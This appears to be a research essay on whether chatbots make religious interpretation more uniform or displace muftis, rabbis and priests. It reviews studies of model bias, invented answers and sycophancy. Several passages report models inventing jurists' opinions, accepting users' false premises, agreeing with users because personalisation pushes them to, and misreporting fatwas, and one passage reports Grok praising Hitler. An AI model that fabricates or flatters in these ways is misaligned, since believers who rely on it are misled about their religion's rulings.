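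Every model treated some religions differently from others. On average, the models supported joining Catholicism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í faith more than leaving them. They did the reverse with Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. But for nine of the 14 identities, fewer than three quarters of the models leaned the same way. Buddhism's average was nearly neutral only because some models strongly favoured it and others strongly disfavoured it. Claude models tended to discourage conversion in general, while other companies' models tended to encourage it.

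An unequal response can still be fair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user who felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses that former members report high psychological costs of leaving. A careful friend might give the same warning, and would have less reason to give it to someone becoming an agnostic. Some religions also do not seek converts. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not call the differences bias.

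Still, some replies took positions that followers of the religions involved might reject. Gemini 3.1 Pro told a Hindu that becoming Bahá'í would be "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". Bahá'ís might well agree, since they regard the founders of several earlier religions as messengers of God, but a Hindu teacher might call it a rejection. The reply reassures the user by making a disputed claim about how the two religions relate.

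These results are evidence against the idea that AI gives everyone the same religious answer, at least on conversion. They are weaker evidence of how much variety users of a single chatbot would see. The study also gave the models almost no context. A real person might mention a spouse, a country where leaving Islam is dangerous, or a quarrel with a particular priest, and the advice should change in response.

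### Do chatbots tell people that scholars disagree?

The 800 questions on the four schools require a one-letter answer, so they can't show whether a chatbot would mention the schools' disagreement in a normal reply. A model might choose the Hanafi option when forced to pick, but explain all four positions when a user asks the same question in their own words. It might also write a confident answer for a school it rarely picks from a list.

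*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) let models write their own answers to 718 questions. The questions were based on 38 law books and covered the four main Sunni schools as well as the Zahiri, Zaydi and Twelver Shia schools. Nine models, nearly all from 2025, answered without looking anything up. Another model marked the answers, and two experts in Islamic law separately marked a sample of 140, with fairly good agreement.

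GPT-5 did best, with 67.65% of its answers correct and about 21% containing false or invented material. Those figures are averages across 13 tasks, and a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267. If every question counted equally, GPT-5 would have scored about 77%. But that score would overstate its ability, because the largest task was only to say whether a given book discusses a given topic, and even a very small model got 98% of those questions right after seeing some examples.

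The most relevant task has 83 questions on whether an author mentions another jurist's opinion and, if so, whose. Jurists have long recorded disagreement this way, so their readers also learn about the opinions they rejected. GPT-5 did better than any other model, but got only 47% right. Few human experts could answer such questions without the book in front of them, but the result suggests that a chatbot working from memory may be unreliable about who disagreed with whom, even when it correctly reports that there was a disagreement.

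A scholar who couldn't remember an opinion would presumably say so, but the models rarely declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of the questions on other jurists' opinions, but no model declined more than 4% overall, by the same average across tasks. The other models mostly guessed. So a user who asks which scholars allow something might get a list that includes an invented supporter, which could be worse than hearing one accurate opinion.

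The task on comparing schools, which sounds the most useful, has only five questions. The published example is about how Abu Hanifa and Abu Yusuf differed on a point of commercial law, although both belonged to the Hanafi school. Elmahjub and colleagues therefore provide very little evidence on how well models explain disagreements between schools. They cite an earlier test, FiqhQA, in which GPT-4o answered 56% of Hanafi questions correctly but only 37% of Maliki ones. A chatbot that listed every school might still describe some much less accurately than others.

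The study also included 51 questions containing a false assumption, such as that a Hanafi law book is a Maliki work. After seeing examples of good answers, the four commercial models accepted between 8% and 25% of these assumptions, while the five open models accepted between 41% and 86%. (The paper's abstract reports six models above 40%, but the detailed results show five.) However, 45 of the 51 assumptions concerned a book's author, school or date, and a model that accepts the wrong date for a law book will not necessarily accept a false ruling.

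Sycophancy could keep answers varied if it led models to accept false rulings from users. But that variety would be no substitute for *ikhtilaf*, in which each scholar has to give reasons that the others can examine.

None of these studies measured how often a chatbot mentions disagreement when a user hasn't asked about it. Researchers could measure this quite easily by asking many models, in everyday language and without naming a school, whether touching one's spouse breaks purity, then counting how many of the four positions each reply includes. They would need to ask in several languages, since a model might give the Shafi'i answer in Malay and the Hanafi one in Turkish. Ahmad's argument that chatbots make disagreement look like consensus is plausible but largely untested.

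### Do models share a secular way of giving advice?

Many people who ask a chatbot about grief or a failing marriage never mention religion, and the chatbot usually doesn't either. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) put 150 such questions to 27 models in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*. The questions, most of them from real conversations with ChatGPT, included how to forgive someone and whether friends may lie to each other. Only about 8% of the answers mentioned any religion, religious leader or religious practice, even counting prayer and meditation.

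Most of the models mentioned religion at rates close to 10%, even though they were made by companies in America, Europe and China. Grok 4.20 was the main exception and mentioned it noticeably more often. The similarity among the other models is the clearest sign in these studies of a shared tendency. Unlike the evidence from the tests on Islamic law, it comes from complete answers to ordinary questions.

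The size of the gap is harder to judge. Wingate and colleagues began with 343 questions and asked 1,125 Americans how likely an answer was to refer to religion. They then kept the 150 questions on which the models fell furthest short of people's expectations. The 8% therefore comes from questions chosen to show the problem, and the rate for everyday advice could be higher. People's expectations also averaged only around "maybe", and the survey asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, not a chatbot.

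Some individual judgements are also questionable. When asked "How old is the universe?", GPT-5.4 gave only the scientific estimate. Wingate and colleagues count this as an omission because the question has religious significance for many people, but most people who ask it probably just want the number. In another example, someone regretted a year of mistakes, and GPT-5.4 suggested talking to a "therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The AI system that scored the answers gave this one a zero, though a spiritual adviser seems close enough to a religious leader to count.

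It is also unclear on which topics models are least likely to mention religion. According to the paper's abstract, they mention it more readily on abstract subjects such as death and meaning than on grief or marriage. But in the results section, Wingate and colleagues write that models scored relatively well on grief and poorly on meaning and purpose. The abstract's version would fit their argument that models treat religion as a philosophical idea instead of a practical help, but the published results do not show which version is correct.

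In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) call this style of advice "procedural secularism". The term means that models avoid religious commitments, put individual choice and personal well-being first, and rely on therapeutic language or on moral ideas that nearly everyone accepts. They tested 20 models on 807 questions about seven areas of life, including health, money, relationships and faith. AI judges scored the answers twice, once by a general standard of human flourishing and once by a Christian one. Scores were about 17 points out of 100 lower by the Christian standard, and 31 points lower on the questions about faith.

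Their description of the style is useful, but the drop in scores is weak evidence for it. Scores on the Christian standard depend on biblical grounding and theological coherence, so good advice that never mentions God will usually lose points, and a Muslim scholar's advice might too. The result shows that, as expected, models do not give distinctively Christian answers to people who haven't asked for them, but it doesn't show that the answers are alike.

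Both groups also have a stake in the subject. Skytland and the other lead authors work for Gloo, the church-technology company that was Barna's research partner. Wingate's group belongs to a consortium of mostly religious universities that wants AI to represent religion better. These stakes don't make the findings false, and Wingate and colleagues say explicitly that they are not accusing the models of hostility to religion.

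The study of conversion supports them on that point. When users raised religion themselves, models were on average warmer towards becoming Catholic than becoming an atheist. The models therefore seem to share a habit of leaving religion out until the user brings it up. Companies may have good reasons for this, since a grieving atheist might be upset to hear about heaven. Users who want religious advice can ask for it, and may get quite a different answer. However, these studies did not test how much an ordinary answer changes when users say they are Muslim or Jewish.

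As with the metaphors about time, there is no comparison with people's answers. Doctors, newspaper advice columnists and many friends would also answer a question about heartbreak without mentioning God, though a pastor probably would mention him. Whether chatbots' secular answers make moral advice more uniform therefore depends on where people would otherwise have gone for it. Someone who would have used a search engine may lose little, but someone who would have asked a priest loses a religious view of the problem.

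The register could also contribute to displacement even if chatbots give no religious rulings. In informal trials before their study, Wingate and colleagues noticed that models often suggested talking to a friend, teacher or coach, but rarely to a pastor, priest or imam. A person who follows that advice may get good help, but their religious leader won't hear about the question.

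## Will many competing chatbots keep interpretation plural?

Competing chatbots will probably preserve some differences between religious communities, but they could still reduce the variety within each one. They could also leave people with different answers and little reason to discuss them.

If every chatbot gives the same ruling on whether touching a spouse breaks ritual purity, a Malaysian Muslim and a Turkish Muslim will get the same answer. If each sect or movement runs its own chatbot, the Malaysian might get the Shafi'i rule and the Turk the Hanafi one. If the answer depends on what each person has told the chatbot before, two brothers in the same house may get different rulings.

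### What pushes towards each outcome

Rivals don't necessarily offer different things. Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, gives the example of American television news, which three networks dominated for decades. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of their newscasts. With so few competitors, a network gained little by being different, and all three relied heavily on officials and established institutions. A channel has more to gain from standing out when it competes with dozens of others.

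General assistants are more like the three networks, because few companies can afford to train the strongest models. Islamic chatbots are closer to cable television, since there are many of them and a new one has to give people a reason to install it.

Jerusalem Demsas points out in The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* that the big AI companies also train on overlapping text and hire from the same few thousand researchers. She cites a test in which her colleague Kelsey Piper put 15 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The models tended to express liberal, secular values, even in languages whose typical speakers don't share them. The test was small and used older models, but its results fit Wingate and colleagues' finding that chatbots rarely bring up religion.

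Small developers often build on the same companies' models. QuranGPT, for example, runs on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to Ahmad. A developer can still push an app towards one school by choosing its library and writing its instructions. This should work fairly well for touch, which the old law books cover in detail, but less well for hair transplants or cryptocurrency, where the library may contain nothing. Unless the app declines to answer, it will fall back on what the underlying model learned in training. Rival apps built on one model could therefore disagree about the old questions but give the same answers to the new ones. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to test. The Saudi-backed HUMAIN Chat avoids the problem by using a separate model, ALLAM-34B, trained on Arabic and Islamic texts, but most religious bodies could not afford to do the same.

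Instructions can also produce unintended results. Demsas recalls that Elon Musk's company xAI told its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and the company had to undo many of the changes. One analysis still rated a later version as left-leaning. An instruction to follow the Hanafi school is much narrower and may well work better, but the models Abdelaal and colleagues tested did not always keep to the school named in a question.

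Personalisation pushes chatbots towards giving each user their own answer. Many assistants now remember past conversations or keep a profile of the user, so they can learn which school someone follows, but also which rulings they would like to hear. Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, reports that researchers at MIT and Penn State found that, over long conversations, such features often made models more likely to agree too readily or to mirror the user's point of view. This sycophancy can look the same as respect for a person's school unless the person wants something the school forbids.

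The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) draws on its two authors' own experience with AI in research and publishing to describe a loop, like the one in Dohnány et al., between a user's biases and a personalised assistant. Evidence from across a company's users is harder to interpret. HotAir's *ChatGPT is Full of Nonsense* (2025) quotes a Washington Post review of chats in which ChatGPT began its replies with something like "yes" or "correct" almost ten times as often as with "no" or "wrong". This may be because people mostly ask questions to which the answer is yes.

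A personal conversation with a chatbot doesn't always produce a personal answer. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?* observes that each exchange may feel special even though millions of people are asking for advice in the same way. It cites Doshi and Hauser, who found that AI made individuals more creative but reduced the variety of what they produced as a group.

### Counting variety at different levels

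Whether chatbots keep interpretation plural also depends on which group you look at. Entropy, a measure of variety from information theory, helps show this. Measured in bits, it is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions you need to work out a randomly chosen believer's answer. It is 0 if everyone gives the same answer, 1 if two answers are equally common, and 2 if four are. If *p* is the share of people who hold an answer, entropy is the sum of −*p* × log₂ *p* over all the answers.

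If a population consists of four equally large communities, each split evenly between two answers that nobody outside it holds, then an eighth of the population holds each of the eight answers. Two yes-or-no questions can identify someone's community, and one more can identify their answer. The population therefore has 3 bits of variety, 2 between communities and 1 within them.

| What people use | Whole population | Between communities | Within each community |
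|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbots | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| One chatbot per community, with one answer each | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| One chatbot for everyone, with one answer | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Personal chatbots that agree with each user | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| One chatbot that gives each user one of the eight answers at random | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

If each community has its own chatbot, the communities stay as distinct as before, but each loses one of its two answers. Someone comparing only the communities would miss this loss, but a person who had grown up in one of them and held the lost view would notice it.

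The random chatbot has the opposite effect. All eight answers survive and every community becomes more varied, but you can no longer predict anything about people's beliefs from their community. The population as a whole is as plural as ever, but it no longer contains four distinct traditions.

These cases are extreme because everyone switches. If a shared chatbot moved a random half of the population to one of the eight answers and the rest kept their own, entropy would fall only to about 2.2 bits. A shared chatbot could therefore change many people's minds before entropy fell enough to cause alarm.

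The total could also be the same with personal chatbots as with none. Without chatbots, a Shafi'i whose neighbour prays without washing again might ask why, and a teacher with both of them in class would have to give reasons. If each has a chatbot that agrees with them, neither needs to ask, and they stop arguing even though they still disagree.

This matters because people use each other's answers. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) treats variety as a kind of capital, since a community with more perspectives available has more to draw on when it meets a new problem. But an answer that exists only in private chats is of little use to anyone else. The Malaysian mufti's office could borrow a Hanafi ruling because Hanafi jurists had published their reasoning.

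Having one chatbot per community is close to what Ahmad calls "algorithmic pluralism". Sunni, Shia, Sufi and Salafi communities are already developing their own systems, which Ahmad thinks preserve doctrinal distinctions and may win users' trust. But Ahmad warns that they could deepen sectarian divides as believers retreat into echo chambers. The risk is greater if developers build for separate sectarian markets and do nothing to help believers understand other sects. Entropy would not measure any of this, since communities can differ by 2 bits whether they respect or despise each other.

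Ahmad has no data on whether sectarian chatbots make people more hostile. Online fatwa sites had already divided along sectarian lines, so a Shia who moves from a Shia website to a Shia chatbot may be no more isolated than before. The change is bigger for someone who used to browse several sites. These chatbots can also be too broad to preserve a tradition's internal differences. Most of those in Ahmad's comparison are simply Sunni, so they could keep Sunni and Shia Islam apart while blending the four Sunni schools.

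### Does AI unite opinion or weaken authority?

Writers on politics and the news are having a similar argument. In a March 2026 essay on AI and public opinion, the philosopher Dan Williams mainly claims that social media shifted power from experts to the masses, while language models are "a technocratising force" that shifts influence back (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). According to Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus*, Williams thinks chatbots have advantages over human experts because they can answer each person's questions patiently and without condescension. He also concedes that expert opinion is often biased and wrong, and that the change might reduce the diversity of ideas in society.

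Demsas also expects AI to restore a shared picture of reality, though not necessarily a true one. Users can get a chatbot to argue for almost anything, but Demsas thinks this matters less while a handful of companies produce the models. In Demsas's account, printing worked similarly, spreading a great deal of disagreement while also establishing a London standard for written English. Matthews thinks printing drove people apart but also expects chatbots to bring them together, so the two writers evidently don't base that conclusion on the history of printing.

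The most common objection to the claim that chatbots will make opinion converge is that they are sycophantic. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes a Financial Times column in which John Burn-Murdoch groups AI with radio and television, which favoured elites and experts. An article in UnHerd (2026) replies that models which tell people what they want to hear hardly support the claim of convergence. Matthews shares some of this doubt, but thinks severe cases affect a minority of users after very long conversations, and that lawsuits will encourage companies to fix the problem.

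Religion is a difficult case for Williams and Demsas even without sycophancy. Their argument works best for subjects like vaccines, on which most qualified people agree, but they have disagreed about touch for more than a thousand years. A chatbot that faithfully passed on expert opinion would have to report several positions, and one that gives a single ruling has taken sides between experts. With grief or a failing marriage, it isn't clear who the experts are, and a chatbot that favours mainstream expertise will probably prefer therapists to priests.

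The Princeton sociologist Zeynep Tufekci is more worried about institutions. In the abstract of her NeurIPS talk *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, she argues that societies have long treated doing difficult things well as proof of effort or skill. AI makes many of these things easy, so doing them well no longer proves either. For example, a scholarly-sounding sermon full of Arabic citations used to be decent evidence that the preacher had studied.

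In its *Executive Summary*, Tufekci's group at Princeton's AI and Society Lab also expects some companies to copy social media's business model and design chatbots to keep people talking. A few corporations would then provide "answers, advice, flattery, and companionship" to billions of people. King's College London's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026) summarises a lecture in which Tufekci asked what it means for people, especially the young, to turn to chatbots for company and advice.

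Williams and Demsas could be right about beliefs while Tufekci is right about institutions. If everyone in a town accepted the same chatbot's rulings and nobody spoke to the imam, the town would have more shared beliefs (homogenisation) and a weaker religious authority (displacement). The podcast *AI and the Future of Finding Information* (2026) raises the worry that a chatbot gives one authoritative answer where a search engine gives thousands of results, but it also warns that AI-tailored realities could deepen polarisation.

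Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, takes a third position, that AI will reduce experts' power over everyone else. In religion, a believer might use a chatbot to check a mufti's sources and go back with better questions. The believer would defer to the mufti less but still consult him.

### Turks who ask whether something is permitted

Selim Koru (2026), in *Does AI rebuild authority or dissolve it?*, considers this dispute through the case of Turkey. Koru looked at Google searches for "caiz mi" (Turkish for "is it religiously permitted?"), which people combine with subjects such as shellfish, organ transplants, particular banks and cryptocurrency. These searches rose quickly from the mid-2000s and began to decline in the 2020s. Koru guesses that people are starting to ask chatbots like ChatGPT instead.

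The chart can't confirm that guess. Google Trends, where Koru found the data, measures a term's share of all searches, so the share for "caiz mi" could fall because people were searching more for other things. ChatGPT came out in late November 2022 and can't explain any decline before then. Some people may also have switched to YouTube clerics, whom Koru considers more compelling than those the state appoints. But the decline could also understate the move to AI, because Google now puts AI-written answers above many of its results, and a person who reads one has still made a search. Demsas cites a Pew study from March 2025 in which people were half as likely to click on a link when such an answer appeared.

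If Koru is right, chatbots are mostly replacing websites, which had already replaced clerics for many of these questions. Turkey has a large state religious body, Diyanet, which follows the Hanafi school, but Koru thinks it has been losing authority for at least a century. In the 1950s, one religious order taught that Muslims should not pray with Diyanet's imams. By the 2000s, people were comparing opinions online and accepted Diyanet's as one of many Islamic ones. They could also read independent Turkish sites and the Turkish version of a Saudi site.

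A move to chatbots could therefore make Turkish opinion more uniform even if people kept asking imams as many questions as before. Someone who used to compare three websites may now read one answer. If that answer usually matches Diyanet's, AI would restore some of the influence the state had lost. It would also reduce variety within Turkey, where many Kurds follow the Shafi'i school and wash again after touching a spouse.

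The result could be different if believers can talk a chatbot into another answer. Koru asks whether authority would then pass from the clergy to the individual believer, "armed with his own interpretation machine". One way to find out is to try to argue chatbots out of the official ruling, as Koru did. A chatbot that kept giving the official ruling would fit what Williams and Demsas expect, but if its answer changed, a determined user could choose the ruling. Koru tried this with only two chatbots, though, and Koru, who isn't religious, may argue differently from a believer who is afraid of sinning.

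### Which outcome does the evidence favour?

When people ask short questions and reveal little about themselves, the evidence suggests that chatbots share an outlook but differ somewhat in their rulings. Models from different companies seldom bring up religion unprompted, but they lean towards different schools of law and give different advice about conversion. Matthews expects these short questions to matter most, because few people customise their chatbots much. That argument is weaker now that an assistant can automatically build a profile of the user.

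One answer per user looks more likely in long conversations with people who have made their wishes clear. The evidence for this comes mostly from research on other subjects. Elmahjub and colleagues found that models varied a great deal in how readily they accepted false statements about Islamic law. The evidence for one answer per sect is the thinnest. Ahmad shows that many sect-specific products exist, but not how many people rely on them instead of a general assistant.

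A single worldwide ruling on touch therefore seems less likely than a shared secular tone with rulings that vary by model and user. The entropy of those rulings could still be fairly high. But much of the variety would be accidental, like the random chatbot's answers, because the ruling a believer received would depend on which app they opened or how they phrased the question.

Researchers could find out how accidental it is by adapting a sycophancy study from the British government's AI Security Institute, which gave three models the same content phrased as a question, a plain statement, a belief and a firm conviction. In a religious version, researchers could ask a chatbot whether touch breaks purity, then tell it "I'm convinced that it doesn't", and finally tell it "I follow the Shafi'i school". A chatbot that preserved traditions would change its ruling when the user named a school, but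 not when the user just sounded sure.

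## What do local muftis, priests and rabbis provide that an AI answer service does not?

A local authority is a mufti, priest, rabbi or other teacher who answers questions for a particular community and can get to know the person asking. A good one finds out why the person is asking, fits the answer to the person and the place, and takes responsibility for it afterwards. Some also hold an office that gives their words an effect the same words would not have from anyone else. AI could do part of this work and imitate more of it, but the traditions' current rules bar it from holding these offices. However, many local authorities do the work badly, and many believers have nobody to ask.

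### Finding out who is asking, and why

The anthropologist Hussein Agrama spent two years in Cairo studying family courts and the Fatwa Council of al-Azhar, according to Saif's (2015) review of his book. In *A Typology of Fatwas*, Skovgaard-Petersen (2015) recounts a consultation Agrama witnessed. A man was in danger of starting an affair with a married woman, and the mufti advised him to masturbate instead, as the lesser evil. Many jurists forbid masturbation, and a mufti who heard only a general question about it would probably have repeated the prohibition.

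Skovgaard-Petersen calls answers like this "ephemeral" fatwas. Muftis give them aloud or on a piece of paper, and usually nobody keeps them. The mufti can consider the asker's motives and personality, and may settle for advice that brings the person closer to an Islamic life but not all the way. Agrama also saw the fatwa mainly as guidance in how to live. That helped explain why Egyptians often followed the Council's answers, which nobody enforces, while distrusting the courts, whose judgments are binding.

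For *The Interconnection of Legal and Social Norms in the Practice of Fatwa-Giving* (2013), Najah Nadi Ahmad observed 140 sessions at another Cairo institution, Dar Al-Ifta, mostly in July 2012. Most concerned marital disputes, and some depended on whether the couple were still married. In Islamic law, an ambiguous phrase such as "go back to your family" generally ends a marriage only if the husband meant it to. The mufti therefore has to ask the husband what he meant and decide whether to believe him.

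A chatbot could ask the same question. In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, ‘Ayyad, objects that a machine may respond only to the words someone types, while a scholar has to understand the person behind them. This is fair about a chatbot that answers immediately, but developers can tell it to ask first. It would be harder for a chatbot to judge whether the husband is telling the truth, though muftis presumably get this wrong too. Muftis who answer online have the same difficulty. In *Cyber-Muftis, Digital Fatwas, and the Ongoing Transformation of Religious Authority*, Caeiro thinks it almost impossible for them to study people's motives as they would face to face.

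### Giving two people different answers

In one hadith, a man asks Muhammad whether he may embrace his wife while fasting, and Muhammad allows it. Another man asks the same question, and Muhammad forbids it. The companion who reported this explained that the first man was old and the second was young.

In a manual for muftis, the thirteenth-century jurist al-Nawawi recounts that two men asked Muhammad's cousin Ibn Abbas whether a murderer could repent. Ibn Abbas told the first man no and the second yes. He explained that he had seen in the first man's eyes an intention to kill. The second man had already killed someone and came to him humbled, and Ibn Abbas did not want to drive him to despair.

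Authorities in other traditions have similar discretion. Moses Isserles, the rabbi who wrote the glosses on Karo's code, sometimes permitted a doubtful food he would otherwise have forbidden if the person asking was poor or faced a heavy loss, so two families could ask about the same defect in a chicken and get different rulings. Catholic canon law requires a priest hearing confessions to set a penance that suits the penitent's condition as well as the sins.

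A sycophantic chatbot would also give different people different answers, but in the wrong way. Ibn Abbas refused to reassure the first man because the man wanted reassurance, but the chatbot would be more likely to reassure him for that reason. Human discretion can go wrong in the same way, since a rabbi may be more lenient with friends or donors.

An answer fitted to one person may also mislead another. In the Talmud, the Babylonian rabbi Rava tells two students what to do if they find a flaw in one of his written rulings. While he is alive, they should bring it to him, and he will either explain it or withdraw it. After his death, they should not tear it up, because he might have had a good reason, but they should not learn from it either, because a judge can go only by what he sees.

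A ruling can spread beyond the person who asked for it, even if its author did not intend that. In 1903 Muhammad Abduh, Egypt's Grand Mufti, answered a Muslim from the Transvaal in South Africa who had asked, among other things, about wearing European hats. Islamic Law Blog's *Fatwas* (2019) notes that Abduh did not originally mean the answer for a wider audience. But it reached the Egyptian press and caused a public row.

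This creates a problem for a system that learns from text. According to Skovgaard-Petersen, jurists preserved the fatwas that interested other scholars. Muftis who write for newspapers and websites usually leave out personal circumstances because they want an answer that applies to everyone. A model's training data therefore probably contains many general rulings and very few private ones in which a mufti bent the rule to help someone. If so, the model will have learned what muftis say in public, which may be stricter or simpler than what they tell someone in person, though nobody seems to have tested this.

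### Applying local custom

Al-Qarafi, a thirteenth-century jurist in Cairo, told muftis to ask anyone who came from another country about its customs instead of applying their own. He was thinking partly of divorce. Certain phrases had once meant a final divorce in ordinary speech, and the law books recorded that meaning. People had stopped using the phrases that way, but some muftis still followed the books and told couples that their marriages were over.

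In fourteenth-century Damascus, Ibn al-Qayyim wrote that fatwas change with time, place, circumstances, intentions and customs. He thought a mufti who answers everybody from the books does more harm than a doctor who uses a single medical book to treat patients from different countries, with different constitutions.

Nadi Ahmad gives a modern example. Muslims should normally bury one person per grave, but Ali Gomaa, then Egypt's Grand Mufti, allowed Egyptians to bury several together, with a brick arch between the bodies. Cairo had very few plots, and most families couldn't afford land in the desert. They also visited their dead regularly and wanted relatives buried in one place. Gomaa had a precedent, since the early Muslims had buried several men in one grave after the battle of Uhud, but he still needed to know how Egyptians mourn to see that sending families to the desert wouldn't work.

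Rabbis also respected the local teacher's authority. In a Talmudic story, Levi's hosts served him peacock in milk, which most rabbis forbade. Levi's teacher later asked why he had not put his hosts under a ban. Levi replied that the town was Judah ben Betera's, and that perhaps Judah had taught them to follow a rabbi who allowed poultry with milk.

Meerangani, Rosele and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Realm of Fatwa*, argue that AI cannot weigh local custom, a person's intention or the public interest. They also worry that it might depart from the Shafi'i school, which predominates in Malaysia. The claim about custom seems too strong. A language model trained on thousands of pages about Egyptian funerals may have more information about them than a newly arrived mufti, and it can ask the user about the rest, as al-Qarafi advised muftis to do. It will do worse with customs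 that people haven't written down, such as how a particular village understands a husband's angry phrase.

### Answering for the ruling

According to a hadith, if someone gives a fatwa without knowledge, the sin falls on the person who gave it. Many jurists likewise excuse a layperson who asks a qualified mufti in good faith and gets a wrong answer. A mufti therefore takes on part of the responsibility as well as supplying information. A man who relies on a chatbot's view of his divorce has nobody to share that responsibility with. This shared responsibility is perhaps the most important thing a chatbot can't provide, even if it gives the same answer as the mufti.

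al-Sharif (2026), in *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, an article from Jordan's fatwa department, applies this to muftis who use AI themselves. They may use it to collect opinions or index old fatwas, but they remain entirely responsible for the ruling, and may not pass on an answer they don't understand.

In the Mishnah, the early code on which the Talmud comments, the liability is financial. Rabbi Tarfon ruled that a cow without a womb was unfit to eat, so it was fed to dogs. Other rabbis then permitted such animals, after a doctor testified that farmers in Alexandria routinely removed the womb from cows they exported, evidently without killing them. Tarfon assumed he would have to pay for the cow and would lose his donkey as a result. Rabbi Akiva told him that recognised experts were exempt from paying.

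An AI company can correct a mistake or pay compensation, and courts may well require it to. Compensation would make up for the loss of the cow, but no company offers to answer before God for what its service tells a user about their marriage.

### Following up

The Mishnah advises, "make yourself a teacher", and Rabban Gamaliel adds that this will free people from doubt. The *Code of conduct for issuing or receiving Fatwas* from AMJA, a body of American Muslim jurists, similarly tells people to choose a scholar they trust and not to wander between several. If the answer doesn't convince them, they may go to someone more knowledgeable.

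A regular teacher can notice when advice hasn't worked and involve other people. ‘Ayyad points out that the Qur'an tells Muslims to appoint an arbiter from each spouse's family in a serious marital dispute. An imam who knows both families could arrange that, while a chatbot could only suggest it.

But many human authorities don't follow up either. Someone who visits a fatwa office in Cairo may never see the same mufti again. A chatbot with a memory could ask a week later whether the couple had talked, and might be more reliable about it than a busy priest, but it couldn't notice that the husband had stopped coming to the mosque.

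### Holding an office

Under canon law, only a priest can give absolution, and he normally needs a bishop's permission as well as ordination. He need not know anything about the penitent, who can choose any approved confessor, even in an unfamiliar city, and confess from behind a grille. The Vatican's *The Church and Internet* (2002) rules out online sacraments, so a chatbot could not absolve anyone, even if it gave excellent advice and recited the correct words.

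A rabbi's ruling on a particular case also limits other rabbis, because under a Talmudic rule a sage may not simply permit what a colleague has forbidden. Yalta, a rabbi's wife, once showed a bloodstain to a rabbi who ruled it impure, which would have meant abstaining from sex. She took it to a second rabbi, who at first ruled the same way. He changed his mind when she told him that the first rabbi normally permitted such stains but had a sore eye that day. If she had first asked a chatbot to judge a photograph of the stain, the second rabbi would presumably have had no earlier ruling to consider.

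The mufti's office is weaker, since a fatwa doesn't bind the person who asked for it. Islamic law still sets conditions for holding the office, and Egypt's religious authorities have used those conditions to argue against AI.

### Egypt's ruling on AI fatwas

In September 2025 ‘Ayyad ruled on a question from someone who often asked several AI applications about matters in their own life. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta published the ruling in English as *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*. ‘Ayyad begins by saying that AI is lawful in itself, and that whether a particular use is lawful depends on its purpose.

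The ruling then gives the conditions for a mufti, citing the thirteenth-century scholar Ibn al-Salah. A mufti must be a Muslim who is accountable under religious law, honest, upright, of sound mind, vigilant and able to derive rulings. People may not rely on someone who falls short of these conditions, even if that person is learned enough for *ijtihad*. Dar Al-Ifta also requires its muftis to train for three years after university, according to an adviser interviewed by the journalist Casper.

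‘Ayyad argues that Muslims may not rely on AI applications to obtain a fatwa, because their answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings. He also argues that the applications follow no sound method, can't assess the information they receive, and don't adjust to changing customs, a point on which he quotes al-Qarafi.

‘Ayyad concludes that no current application matches the flexibility of a qualified human. The Arabic original, *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء*, likewise says that none does so "until now". This conclusion depends on how well software performs, whereas the condition that a mufti be an accountable Muslim would alone rule out software permanently. By al-Qarafi's principle, a fatwa that depends on the state of software should change when the software does. ‘Ayyad cites experience as evidence of AI's errors but describes no tests.

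The ruling also shows what people lose when a fatwa becomes public. A mufti speaking with this person face to face might have asked why they kept going to AI and whether they had anyone else to ask, questions the published answer doesn't address.

### How well did ChatGPT report scholars' rulings?

Jan (2026), in *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning*, tested whether ChatGPT could report what muftis had already ruled, a more basic task than exercising a mufti's judgement. Jan collected 14 online fatwas on yoga, which some scholars forbid because of its Hindu origins and others allow as exercise. In June 2025, Jan asked GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, about each scholar or institution, with questions such as "What's MUI's fatwā on yoga?" (MUI is the Indonesian Ulema Council). Jan counted an answer as accurate if its conclusion matched the fatwa's, even if its reasoning was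 poor.

Jan marked six of ChatGPT's answers right and eight wrong, and all eight wrong answers were too permissive. ChatGPT linked to a video in which the preacher Assim al-Hakeem forbids yoga, but reported that he allows it, using quotations from a different scholar called al-Hakeem. For a Zambian institution that forbids yoga, it cited a fatwa about cupping as a fertility treatment. When it couldn't find a ruling, it guessed that the scholar would allow yoga.

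The score looks too harsh. Jan counts eight of the 14 fatwas as forbidding yoga outright, and ChatGPT reported two of those correctly, so at most six of the eight answers marked wrong can concern outright bans. At least two must concern institutions that, by Jan's own count, allow yoga on certain conditions. The most likely ones are among the answers on Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, Malaysia's national fatwa council and the website IslamWeb. In each case ChatGPT reported that yoga was acceptable without its spiritual elements, which is close to Jan's own summary of the fatwa.

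| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jan's marking | 6 | 8 |
| If the three doubtful answers count as right | 9 | 5 |

Five serious errors out of 14 would still be a poor result. ChatGPT's answers also varied less than the scholars' did, which matters for homogenisation. Scholars split eight to six by Jan's count, but ChatGPT reported some form of permission in 12 of the 14 cases. A program that always answered "fine as exercise, but leave out the chanting" would have given similar answers.

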